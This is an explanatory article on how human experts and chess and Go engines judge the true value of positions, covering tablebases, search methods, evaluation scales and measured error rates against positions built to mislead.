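# Human experts and game engines as judges of positions built to mislead

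## What is a forced win, and when is it known for certain?

Chess and Go are board games in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, and chance plays no part. Every position in such a game has a definite result under perfect play: a win for one side or, where the rules allow it, a draw. That result is the position's *true value*. Nobody can compute it for most positions that arise in real games, so strong players and *engines* (programs that choose moves and score positions) estimate it. When a player and an engine disagree about who is winning, at least one of them is wrong, and composers, programmers and opponents have found ways to build positions that cause such errors.

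A *forced win* is a position from which one side can win whatever the other side plays. White has a forced win if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White again has a suitable move, and so on until White wins. If Black has a single defence that holds, however hard it is to find, the position is not a forced win, even if every player has lost it as Black.

To put this as a formula, let +1 stand for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win, and let M(p) be the set of positions that the player to move can reach from position p in one legal move. The true value V(p) is then

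$$V(p)=\begin{cases}\text{the result on the board} & \text{if the game is over at } p\\ \max_{q\in M(p)}V(q) & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_{q\in M(p)}V(q) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

White picks the continuation with the highest value and Black picks the one with the lowest, which is why game theorists call V the *minimax* value. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. No one yet knows which of these is true of the starting position.

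*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines an error as a move that makes this value worse for the player who makes it. By that definition, nobody can err in a lost position, since every move leaves it lost. A player can also mistake a drawn position for a won one without committing an error, as long as each move keeps the draw. Anyone who tests a judge therefore has to score the moves separately from the *verdict*, meaning the judgement of the true value.

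### A heap of 21 stones

Ferguson's *Game Theory* begins with a game small enough to solve completely. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a heap of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Is it better to go first?

We can find out who wins by working backward from the end of the game. A player who faces an empty heap has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can win by leaving four.

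| Stones left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |

The pattern repeats, so multiples of four are lost for the player to move and all other numbers are won. Since 21 is not a multiple of four, the first player has a forced win, and can keep it only by taking one stone to leave 20.

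The labelling needs no insight into the game, which makes it useful elsewhere. It starts with the finished positions. Each round then labels a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The process stops when a round adds no new labels.

### Chess and Go in brief

In chess, the rook moves along ranks and files, the bishop along diagonals (so it always stays on squares of one colour), and the queen along all of these. The king moves one square in any direction, and the knight jumps in an L shape. Pawns advance straight ahead, capture diagonally, and turn into a queen, rook, bishop or knight on the far rank. This is called *promotion*, or *underpromotion* if the player chooses a piece other than a queen. Under the laws of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), a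 player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that leaves the opponent no legal move. If the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack, the game is a draw by *stalemate*. A player may also claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Players may not pass, so a player can lose because they have to move, which is called *zugzwang*.

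Go players place stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. The *ko* rule forbids recreating the board position from one move earlier. Players may pass, and when both pass in succession, they count the score. Under the usual computer rules, each side scores its stones plus the empty points it surrounds, and White gets some points for moving second.

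Most arguments in Go are about whether a group is alive or dead, that is, whether the opponent can capture it. At the end of a game, people agree to remove the dead stones. Some computer rule sets instead count every stone still on the board, so a player gets no credit for a dead group they have not captured.

### Tables built backwards from checkmate

The procedure that settles the heap also settles chess endings. A program takes one set of pieces, say king and queen against king, and lists every arrangement with each side to move. Because of symmetry, it needs to place the lone king on only ten of the 64 squares. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 37,200 arrangements. The program labels the checkmates, then the positions from which the stronger side can give mate at once, then those in which the defender cannot avoid such a position,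 and so on. Unlike in the heap, positions in chess can repeat endlessly, so some never get a label, and these are the draws. The finished list, called a *tablebase*, gives researchers an exact standard for counting people's errors.

Captures and promotions lead from one table to another, so the tables must be built in order, starting with those that have the fewest pieces and, where the number of pieces is equal, the fewest pawns. A table that leaves out unlikely branches is no longer exact. *Op1*, a February 2026 article by the free chess site Lichess, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. An exact table for this ending requires 175 eight-piece endings, because pawns may promote to any piece in any order. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce the number to eight, but some of the labels would be false.

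Complete tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced the first free set, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished in 2018. It covers about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions with eight pieces, and only some have been covered. Marc Bourzutschky computed those in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Only a capture can break up such a pair and allow either pawn to promote, so he could compute these positions without the rest of the eight-piece tables. They make up 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice. Some nine-piece positions with two facing pairs have also been computed. Lichess says full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

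De Man has since written a program that could in principle produce them on ordinary hardware. Posting in May 2026 as syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man reported two finished eight-piece tables, put the complete set at 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and did not expect it before 2030 is over. The table for four knights against two rooks took 5 hours and 40 minutes. Its counts of wins, draws and losses agree with the ones Bourzutschky had obtained earlier, which is the sort of check that makes tablebases trustworthy. (A second check compares each label with the labels one move further on.)

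Going from seven pieces to eight multiplied the number of positions by about ninety. At that rate, twelve pieces would take tens of millions of times the disk space of eight, and chess starts with 32. A proof about the starting position alone could skip most positions, because it needs only one good move at each turn for the side whose result it establishes, along with every reply by the other side. Researchers proved this way that checkers is a draw, but chess is far too large for the same approach.

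Forced wins are harder to establish in Go than in chess. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ or about 10¹⁷² arrangements, including illegal ones. Go also lacks a convenient position from which to begin the analysis. Captures thin out a chessboard, so the last positions of a game are often simple, whereas a Go board fills up and its final positions are crowded.

### Computation, proof and estimate

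A tablebase entry is certain because a program has gone through every possibility. A forward search can be just as certain if it follows every defence to checkmate. "Mate in four" is then a fact about the position rather than an opinion.

People can also reach certainty without checking every position, by giving a strategy and showing that it cannot fail. In the heap game, a player who has left 20 stones answers one with three, two with two and three with one. Each exchange removes four stones, so the opponent is eventually left with none to take. The same argument works for a heap of four million, without a table of positions. In chess, suppose White has a king, an edge pawn and a bishop that cannot attack the pawn's promotion square, and Black's bare king is already in that corner. Black shuttles between the corner and a neighbouring square. White can never give check in the corner, and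 taking away all the neighbouring squares produces stalemate. A set-up that the side with more material cannot break is called a *fortress*. In Go, a group that surrounds two separate empty points, or *eyes*, is alive for good. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played into one while the other is open captures nothing and has no liberty of its own, so most rule sets forbid the move.

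It is even possible to prove which player can force a win without knowing the winning first move. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular chocolate bar and removing it along with everything above and to the right of it. Whoever takes the poisoned bottom-left square loses. Suppose the first player removes only the top-right corner. Either this wins or the second player has a winning reply. That reply would have removed the corner anyway, so the first player could have opened with it. The first player can therefore win on every bar bigger than one square. Ferguson remarks that the proof "gives no hint on how to find the first move".

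Everything else is estimation, including nearly all of what experts and engines conclude about middlegames. Anderson and colleagues note that engines find strong moves in arbitrary positions, "but with no absolute guarantees on move quality in most cases". An engine may score one move above another even when both lead to the same result. A large score in White's favour is evidence of a forced win, often excellent evidence, but it isn't proof, as a tablebase entry is.

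Sometimes a position's result is uncertain when it is played and becomes known for certain later. In the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached an ending in which Black had exactly one drawing move, a bishop retreat into the corner. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the eight-piece tables now confirm it. Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew an ending in 1976 that the same tables show is a win for White, though winning it is tricky even with an engine's help.

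### The same position under different rules

A position's true value depends on the rules. If the player who takes the last of the 21 stones loses instead of winning, heaps of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 are lost for the player to move. The first player, who had a forced win under the original rule, now loses against correct play.

In chess the fifty-move rule does the same. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed in 1851 that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by building a fortress. Tablebases disproved this. The bishops generally win, but the hardest positions take 66 moves to reach mate or a winning capture of the knight, which is too long if the defender may claim a draw after fifty. From 1988 to 1992 the federation allowed 75 moves in this ending, among others, and then withdrew the exception, so the same position was a win in 1990 and a draw in 1993. It is a win again today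 in correspondence chess, where a player may claim the result from a seven-piece tablebase and the fifty-move rule does not apply.

Chess players call a win that the fifty-move rule spoils a *cursed win*. Such wins can become very long as pieces are added. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes an eight-piece position in which the winning side needs 584 moves to convert. The seven-piece Syzygy tables account for the fifty-move rule, while Bourzutschky's eight-piece tables ignore it and measure the distance to a winning capture, promotion or mate.

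The rule also means that a diagram of the board does not fully describe a position. If 99 single moves have gone by without a capture or pawn move, a player about to be mated can escape by making one more quiet move and claiming a draw. Castling rights and earlier repetitions can also affect the result, and a diagram does not show them either.

### Positions constructed to mislead

An *adversarially constructed position* is one that somebody composed, computed or steered into so that a judge would misjudge it. The judge may be a person or an engine, and a position that fools one may be easy for the other. People or programs select these positions for the errors they cause, so a judge's error rate on them is no guide to that judge's reliability in ordinary play.

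The oldest positions built to mislead are the work of chess composers. An *endgame study* presents a position with a task, "White to play and win" or "White to play and draw", and the composer supplies a solution that solvers are meant to overlook. The solution amounts to a claimed proof, and it can be faulty. Erik Pogosyants composed a study whose point was a surprise mate by castling, but a tablebase showed that a plain pawn move also wins. Composers had believed that queen and bishop against two rooks was a draw. Tablebases proved it a win for the queen and bishop, which invalidated nearly every study that relied on the old belief.

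A computer can find misleading positions by generating or searching through many positions and keeping those where the judge's verdict differs from a reference. If the reference is a tablebase, the judge is certainly wrong. If it is a stronger engine, or the same engine given more time, both verdicts are estimates, and the reference may be the one that is wrong.

The third route is actual play. An adversary, human or program, plays against an engine and steers the game towards positions that the engine misjudges. The engine chooses half of the moves, so the trap works only if the engine plays into it, perhaps because it misjudged something twenty moves earlier. If the adversary wins from a position that was drawn or lost for it, the engine must have made a mistake, but the result does not show when. The engine may have had a forced win until three moves before the end, in which case a confident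 score in its own favour was correct for most of the game.

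## How do engines and expert players reach a verdict?

Engines and people estimate a position's true value by looking part of the way ahead and judging the positions they reach, rather than following every line to the end of the game. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, examines huge numbers of positions and spends less than a microsecond judging each. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero and the Go engine KataGo examine far fewer, but judge each with a much larger neural network. A grandmaster examines perhaps a hundred positions.

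### Alpha-beta search

Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B. An engine examines A first and finds that White comes out half a pawn ahead against Black's best reply. It then turns to B, and the first reply it examines wins a white rook. The engine can skip Black's other replies to B, because Black could always choose to win the rook, and A is already better for White than that. *Alpha-beta search* is minimax with this shortcut, and it gives the same answer as examining every move.

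How many positions an engine can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 656 billion ways to play the next eight half-moves (one move by one player each). If the engine always tries the best move first, it needs to judge only about 1.6 million of the resulting positions. Engines therefore search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and use each round's results to order the moves for the next.

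The engine must still evaluate the positions at the end of its search. Stockfish used to do this with features that programmers had chosen and weighted, such as material, mobility and king safety. In 2020 the project added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its last calculation instead of starting again. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 searches over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

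The Stockfish team trained Stockfish 19, the current version, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. Agreement between Stockfish and Leela is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two engines with nothing in common.

An evaluation made in the middle of an exchange is unreliable. If a queen has just captured a pawn and the opponent can recapture, counting the pieces at that moment gives the wrong answer. Engines usually address this with a *quiescence search*, which plays out captures and other unfinished tactics before evaluating the position (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

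The Stockfish project's FAQ estimates that a search which skipped nothing would stall at a depth of eight or ten half-moves. Stockfish reaches 50 by skipping moves that probably don't matter. In one shortcut, it tests what happens if the player to move passes. If the position is still good enough for that player, some real move is presumably at least as good, and the engine searches no further. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where passing would be the best move, so Stockfish tries to detect such positions and avoid using the shortcut there.

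Stockfish skips most of the available moves, so a search to depth 50 doesn't cover everything that can happen in the next 25 moves. At that depth, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per position on average, out of the 20 to 40 available, or some 640 million positions in all. The FAQ says that the engine "just throws away 90%+ of the moves", and that this is why it can miss a short mate until it reaches a high depth. A full search finds every mate in five at depth nine.

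Alpha-beta search is very good at tactics because a single refutation, however deep in the tree, immediately changes the value of the move it refutes. But the search can only pass on the evaluations it is given. Suppose one side is a rook ahead but cannot break a fortress, and the network scores every position within reach as +3. The search then also returns +3, and searching deeper changes nothing until some line reaches a draw by rule. The Stockfish team says that version 18 adjusts its evaluations according to patterns found during the search, and that it judges fortresses significantly better than earlier versions did.

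### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth can score a loss as avoided when it has only been delayed beyond that depth. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and world correspondence chess champion, named this the *horizon effect* in the 1970s.

Suppose White's bishop is trapped, and Black will capture it four half-moves from now whatever White does. An engine searching six half-moves ahead finds the loss. But White can attack Black's queen with a pawn, forcing Black to spend a move capturing the pawn. Each pawn sacrifice takes two half-moves, so two of them delay the bishop's loss to the eighth half-move, beyond the engine's search. The engine scores losing two pawns as better than losing a bishop (worth about three pawns), so it gives up the pawns even though the bishop is still trapped.

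Quiescence search removes the crudest cases, and engines also search forcing moves such as checks more deeply than others. Neither helps much against a slow plan made of quiet moves. The eight-piece ending that takes 584 moves to win is more than a thousand half-moves from its conclusion. An engine might still evaluate it as a win if its network has learned that such endings are usually won, but the search would have contributed almost nothing to that verdict.

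### Search guided by a neural network

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, does not use the hand-written rules for skipping moves. Its neural network has two outputs. The *policy* output gives each legal move a probability based on how promising it looks before any search. The *value* output estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leela Chess Zero and KataGo use the same design.

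The network learns from *self-play*, that is, from games the engine plays against itself. AlphaZero began with random settings and played 44 million games of chess in training, with 800 visits per move. After each game the program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value output, so the first term pushes v towards z. The second term pushes the policy p towards π, the share of search visits that went to each move. The last term keeps the parameters small. Since the search usually picks better moves than the raw policy, the policy improves by imitating it, and the next search starts from a better policy.

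LCZero's *Alphazero Primer*, from the developers of Leela Chess Zero, describes the search as a loop. Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the engine hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates it, and the engine uses the result to update the average at every position along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's turns. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits. On the way down, it always follows the move a with the highest value of

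$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

- Q(a) is the average of the values found so far after move a, from the point of view of the player to move.
- P(a) is the move's *prior*, the probability that the policy output gave it.
- N is the number of visits to the current position (the "parent"), and n(a) is the number that went on to try a.
- c is a constant that sets how much the engine explores.

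The search visits a move if it has done well so far, or if the policy favours it and the search has visited it little. The part of the formula that covers the second case shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as it visits others.

An unvisited move has no average value, so the engine has to assume one. Leela and KataGo take the parent's average and subtract a penalty that grows as the search tries more of the likely moves. The penalty is at most 0.2 in the version of KataGo described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) counts an unvisited move as a loss.

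Now suppose the winning move looks absurd, and the policy gives it a prior of 0.001. Its assumed Q is 0.3 below that of the favourite, and c is 1.5. The favourite has had nearly all the visits, so its exploration term is close to zero. The engine first tries the absurd move when

$$1.5\times0.001\times\sqrt{N}>0.3,\quad\text{so}\quad\sqrt{N}>200\quad\text{and}\quad N>40{,}000$$

The number of visits needed before the engine first tries a move grows with the inverse square of the move's prior. A prior of 0.001 requires 40,000 visits, so a prior of 0.0001 would require four million. One try may not settle the move's value. At a prior of 0.001, the first try raises n to 1 and halves the exploration term, so if the gap in Q stays the same, the second try comes only after 160,000 visits. Only visits to the position where the move is possible count. If that position lies in a line that receives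 one per cent of the search, the engine needs four million visits in total before it first tries a move with a prior of 0.001.

The wait depends on the constants but remains long. With Wu's settings (c = 1.1 and a gap of 0.2), it is about 33,000 visits. *Chess AI* (2021) gives a version of the formula for AlphaZero in which c grows with the logarithm of the visits. If c starts at 2.5, as in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, the move in the example would get its first visit after about 10,500 visits.

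During training, engines add random noise to the priors at the start of each search so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried. Wu noticed that the search could still abandon a good move found this way if its first evaluation was negative, so Wu made KataGo's training searches visit such moves a minimum number of additional times.

The guided search also averages values, whereas alpha-beta search takes the best or worst one. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel, while minimax carries the largest errors up to the root. But an average is slow to reflect a newly found refutation. Say a move has had 1,000 visits with an average of +0.8, and the search then finds a reply that wins outright for the opponent. After another 100 visits, each returning −1, the average is still +0.64. Alpha-beta search would have dropped to −1 at once.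 Averaging also doesn't correct the network when it misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction, because those errors don't cancel.

The method works extremely well in ordinary play. Silver and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match with the Stockfish of the time, while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second. Stockfish retook the lead after it adopted NNUE. Much of the skill is in the network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's strongest network at the time, choosing moves without search, played about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than any human. But with the constants in the example, a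 search of 4,096 visits never tries a move whose prior is below about 0.3 per cent.

Because the engine trains by self-play, its value output estimates how games between copies of itself end, which may differ from the position's true value. If a position has one drawing defence and every copy overlooks it, the attacker wins all the training games, and the network learns that the position is won. Self-play does correct errors that a copy can punish, and Wang and colleagues expect training to have already removed most weaknesses that are easy to find. But self-play gives little information about positions that neither copy would enter, so the network's estimate there is an extrapolation.

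### What +3 and 95 per cent mean

A chess score of +3 once meant an advantage of about three pawns, and many people still read it that way. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) explains +200 centipawns as roughly two extra pawns. Stockfish's developers gave up that meaning in November 2022 because NNUE's numbers no longer had a stable connection to the value of a pawn. *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (Next Chess Move, 2022) records that the score at which Stockfish won half its games against itself had risen from 1.13 in June 2020 to 1.67 in July 2022. The developers fixed that score at 1.00.

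They still have to readjust the scale from time to time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) describes the adjustment of 1 September 2026, which used about two million games. A position that Stockfish had scored at +0.78 now gets about +1.00, although the engine's play has not changed. For a typical middlegame, the new curve gives the probability of winning from a score s as approximately

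$$W(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1-s)/0.2}}$$

| Score | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish beats itself | 0.7% | 7.6% | 50% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

At a score of 0, nearly all the remaining games are draws. At +3 the game is practically decided, but the score does not mean that the win is forced. The percentages come from games that one engine played against itself at a fast time limit, starting from a standard set of openings. If the losing side missed a draw, the game still counted as a win. A composer's position is not randomly chosen from those games, so the 99.995 per cent does not carry over to it.

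Stockfish reports a forced win either as "mate in" a given number of moves or as a score close to 200. A score close to 200 means that it has found a way into a position that its tablebases list as won. A score of 199.50 means that it reaches that position in 50 half-moves.

A figure of 95 per cent is more ambiguous in chess than in Go. Go engines normally play with a half-point in the scoring that rules out draws, so 95 per cent is the estimated probability of winning. In chess it may be an *expected score*, which counts a draw as half a win. An expected score of 95 per cent could mean 90 per cent wins and 10 per cent draws, or 95 per cent wins and 5 per cent losses. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that this is why Leela's networks have predicted the three results separately since July 2019. Its example is a drawn game in which Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards,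 while Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below one half until move 50.

Among a thousand Go positions that a perfectly calibrated engine scores at 95 per cent, the favoured side should still lose about fifty. A collection of misleading positions may contain only the fifty that the engine got wrong.

### Recognition and calculation in experts

Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably" more human-like than Stockfish's. Psychologists had already found that chess experts owe much of their strength to recognising types of position.

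Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, asked players to think aloud while choosing a move, and published the results in 1946. His grandmasters chose better moves than strong club players, but they didn't look much further ahead or consider many more positions, and seldom considered more than a hundred. When he showed the players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds, only the grandmasters could put nearly every piece back in place.

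William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in 1973 with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After five seconds with a position from a real game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others. They concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, rather than individual pieces. Three players are a very small sample, but later work supports the main result. Fernand Gobet and Simon did find in 1996 that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. Judith Reitman got a similar result to Chase and Simon's in 1976 with a Go master and a beginner. The master's groups overlapped, so one stone could belong to several.

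De Groot's finding about calculation has held up less well. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet reported in 2004 that stronger players do search more and deeper when the position is complicated enough to need it. A player with a good sense of which moves matter can follow a forcing line for many moves. But a forced win must work against every defence, and people check only the defences they think of. If a player overlooks the best reply one time in twenty, they have only about a 60 per cent chance of analysing a line with ten replies without an oversight.

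Recognition can also stop a search too soon. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked chess players to find the shortest win in positions that had both a well-known mating pattern taking five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Many strong players found the familiar mate and missed the quicker one, though players of the same strength could find it when the familiar pattern was unavailable. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected. In a follow-up, players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they had already found.

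Both solutions won, so nobody in this experiment misjudged the position. Players risk misjudging a position when the familiar pattern has a hidden flaw, which composers of studies can include on purpose.

### Arguments that cover every continuation

Experts also have a method that doesn't depend on how far ahead they can calculate. For example, a player may notice that all White's pawns are blocked and that White's only remaining piece is a light-squared bishop. If every black pawn stands on a dark square, the bishop can never attack one, so the player can rule out any plan to win those pawns with the bishop without calculating specific moves.

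To show that a defender can hold, such an argument needs a set S of positions with three properties. The defender has not already lost in any position in S. Every move the attacker can make from a position in S leads to another position in S. On the defender's turn, at least one move stays in S. The defender can then keep the game in S forever. This is how the player who leaves a multiple of four wins the heap game, and how a fortress works in chess. A search to depth 50 checks that the defence holds for 50 half-moves, whereas the argument shows that it holds for any number.

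Go players use a similar shortcut for *ladders*. The attacker leaves a group with a single liberty, the defender extends it and gets two, the attacker takes one away again, and the same shape repeats diagonally across the board. Players look along the diagonal for a stone in the way instead of reading each step. If there is none, the group dies at the edge. KataGo's programmers did not leave ladders entirely to self-play, since the network's input includes a map of the stones that a ladder can capture, as Wang and colleagues mention.

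KataGo also contains a proof procedure, an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976. It proves that a group is safe only if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, so it leaves out many groups that are alive in practice but need their owner to answer a threat correctly. Engines can therefore use a general argument that someone has programmed in, but neither alpha-beta search nor the visit formula produces new ones.

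A human argument is usually weakest where it claims to hold whatever the attacker plays. To show that every attacking move stays within S, the player has to consider even the moves that look senseless, such as giving up a bishop for a pawn to let the king in, or promoting a pawn to a knight. A single exception refutes the proof, and a player who misses it may feel just as certain. If the exception is a short tactical sequence, an engine will often find it within a second.

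## How often is each wrong where the true result is known?

### Two bishops against a knight

Chess experts overlooked an exception of this kind for 132 years. In 1851, Kling and Horwitz claimed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops in a fortress near a corner, with Black's king and knight close together. They published the position without analysis. They thought the bishops usually win, but not if the defender can reach a set-up like this one. According to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the endgame-study magazine *EG*, every authority since then had agreed with them.

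EG's editor, John Roycroft, found a gap in the claim in 1972, because the bishops can drive Black out of the corner. But Black might be able to rebuild the fortress in another corner, and Roycroft thought it "looks as if he can". The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman still judged the fortress "probably a draw" in 1981, according to a programmer's note, NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*. At least one player had won the ending by then. The Spectator's *Brace of bishops* describes a 1975 game in which its columnist, with no idea of the correct plan, tried to crowd the black king and knight into a corner and won the knight in 25 moves. That didn't refute the theory, because the opponent may have made a mistake in a drawn position.

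In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to examine with the chess computer Belle, and Roycroft chose this one. The bishops turned out to win from almost every position, except those where Black has a quick draw. They need 45 moves from the Kling and Horwitz position. The longest win takes 66 moves. White first takes 11 or 12 moves to free a bishop from the corner. Black uses the next 14 or 15 to reach the fortress, and White forces the king and knight out of it. For about 23 moves, which Roycroft described as "not to be found in any book", Black keeps trying to rebuild the fortress and narrowly fails. White wins the knight about a dozen moves later.

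Roycroft's guess in 1972 was wrong, although he had asked the right question. Finding the correct answer meant following a long stretch of play in which White has no plan a person would recognise.

### How often people's moves are wrong

To measure how often players make mistakes, Anderson and colleagues went through about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They took every position with at most six pieces and checked the player's move against a tablebase. They call a move that worsens the position's true value a *blunder*, and they left out positions where no legal move is a blunder, which include all lost positions. According to the 2017 version of the study, which sets out these rules, they also counted a position only the first time it appeared in a game. This gave them 24.6 million decisions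 by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

The study's counts imply that amateurs made roughly 300,000 blunders in 6.6 million decisions, or 4.5 per cent, in the 320,000 most common positions. The researchers concentrated on games in which each side had only three minutes for all its moves.

The error rate depends heavily on the position. If b of the n legal moves are blunders, a player who moves at random blunders with probability β = b/n, which the researchers call the *blunder potential*. Real players do much better than that. Their results roughly fit a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The probability of a blunder is then

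$$\gamma_c=\frac{b}{c\,(n-b)+b}=\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players, which gives these rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs blunder | 0.7% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Top players blunder | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Top players are far better in every column, but moving from one column to the next can matter more than moving from one row to the other. In the data themselves, players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Among the amateurs, an extra 0.2 of blunder potential outweighed 600 rating points. (A lead of only 400 points is worth about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point.)

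Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the decisions were blunders. The program was right 75 per cent of the time when it used the counts of sound and bad moves available to the player and the opponent, 55 per cent when it used only the two players' ratings, and 53 per cent when it used only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the counts didn't improve its accuracy. Ratings helped somewhat when the researchers held the exact position fixed, with accuracy reaching 62 per cent.

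In an online quiz, 720 chess enthusiasts saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the program. The program had an unfair advantage, though, because it used tablebase data on how many of the moves were blunders.

Players blundered much more often once they had less than about ten seconds left, but above that the rate was nearly flat. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position. Presumably they took longer because they didn't know what to do.

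In a few of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but in the examples they show, the player to move has a forced win and cannot lose, so the blunders weren't deliberate gambles. A habit of favoring one's own ideas, like the one Bilalić and colleagues found, could produce the pattern if stronger players have learned a rule that fails in these positions, but we can't tell from a record of moves what the players were thinking.

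### How often chess engines' moves are wrong

A group at the University of Alberta has made the same kind of count for engines. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, asked Leela Chess Zero for one move in each of 20.6 million four-piece positions and 54,000 three-piece positions. They used every position in the chosen endings where a wrong move could change the result. The master's thesis behind the paper, Haque's *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), adds a sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, a difficult five-piece ending. Leela made these proportions of errors:

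| | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 0.009% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| Queen and rook against queen | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

With 1,600 visits, Leela made 89 errors in the 20.6 million four-piece positions, or about one in 230,000. In the five-piece ending, it made an error in about one in 3,600 positions. Training matters as much as search. A network from early in training was wrong in 10 per cent of the four-piece positions without search, and still in 0.8 per cent with 400 visits.

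Without search, Leela erred most often at distances from mate that are rare in the tables, even when the mate was close. This suggests that the network is weakest on positions that were rare in its training, although Haque counted positions in the tables rather than in the training games. A search of 400 visits removed the errors at short distances but left some at longer ones. Still, Leela chose a winning move at once in the longest win in the five-piece ending, 131 half-moves from mate, so a long win is not necessarily hard to start correctly.

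Search occasionally made the choice of move worse. In one position from the same ending, the network alone picked a winning rook move. After 37 visits the search switched to a king move that only draws, and it kept choosing drawing moves until it had made more than 80,000 visits. Haque traces such cases to the value output, which outweighs the policy output in a long search. If the network undervalues most of the positions that follow the winning move, the search switches to another move.

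Stockfish makes mistakes in small endings too. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines without search on 18.4 million positions from 17 endings. Stockfish erred in 1.47 per cent of the won positions and 1.67 per cent of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. Both did poorly in bishop and knight against a pawn, where Stockfish misplayed 4.3 per cent of the wins and 7.5 per cent of the draws. Stockfish's highest error rate was 9.6 per cent, in the rare positions where a rook holds a draw against a queen.

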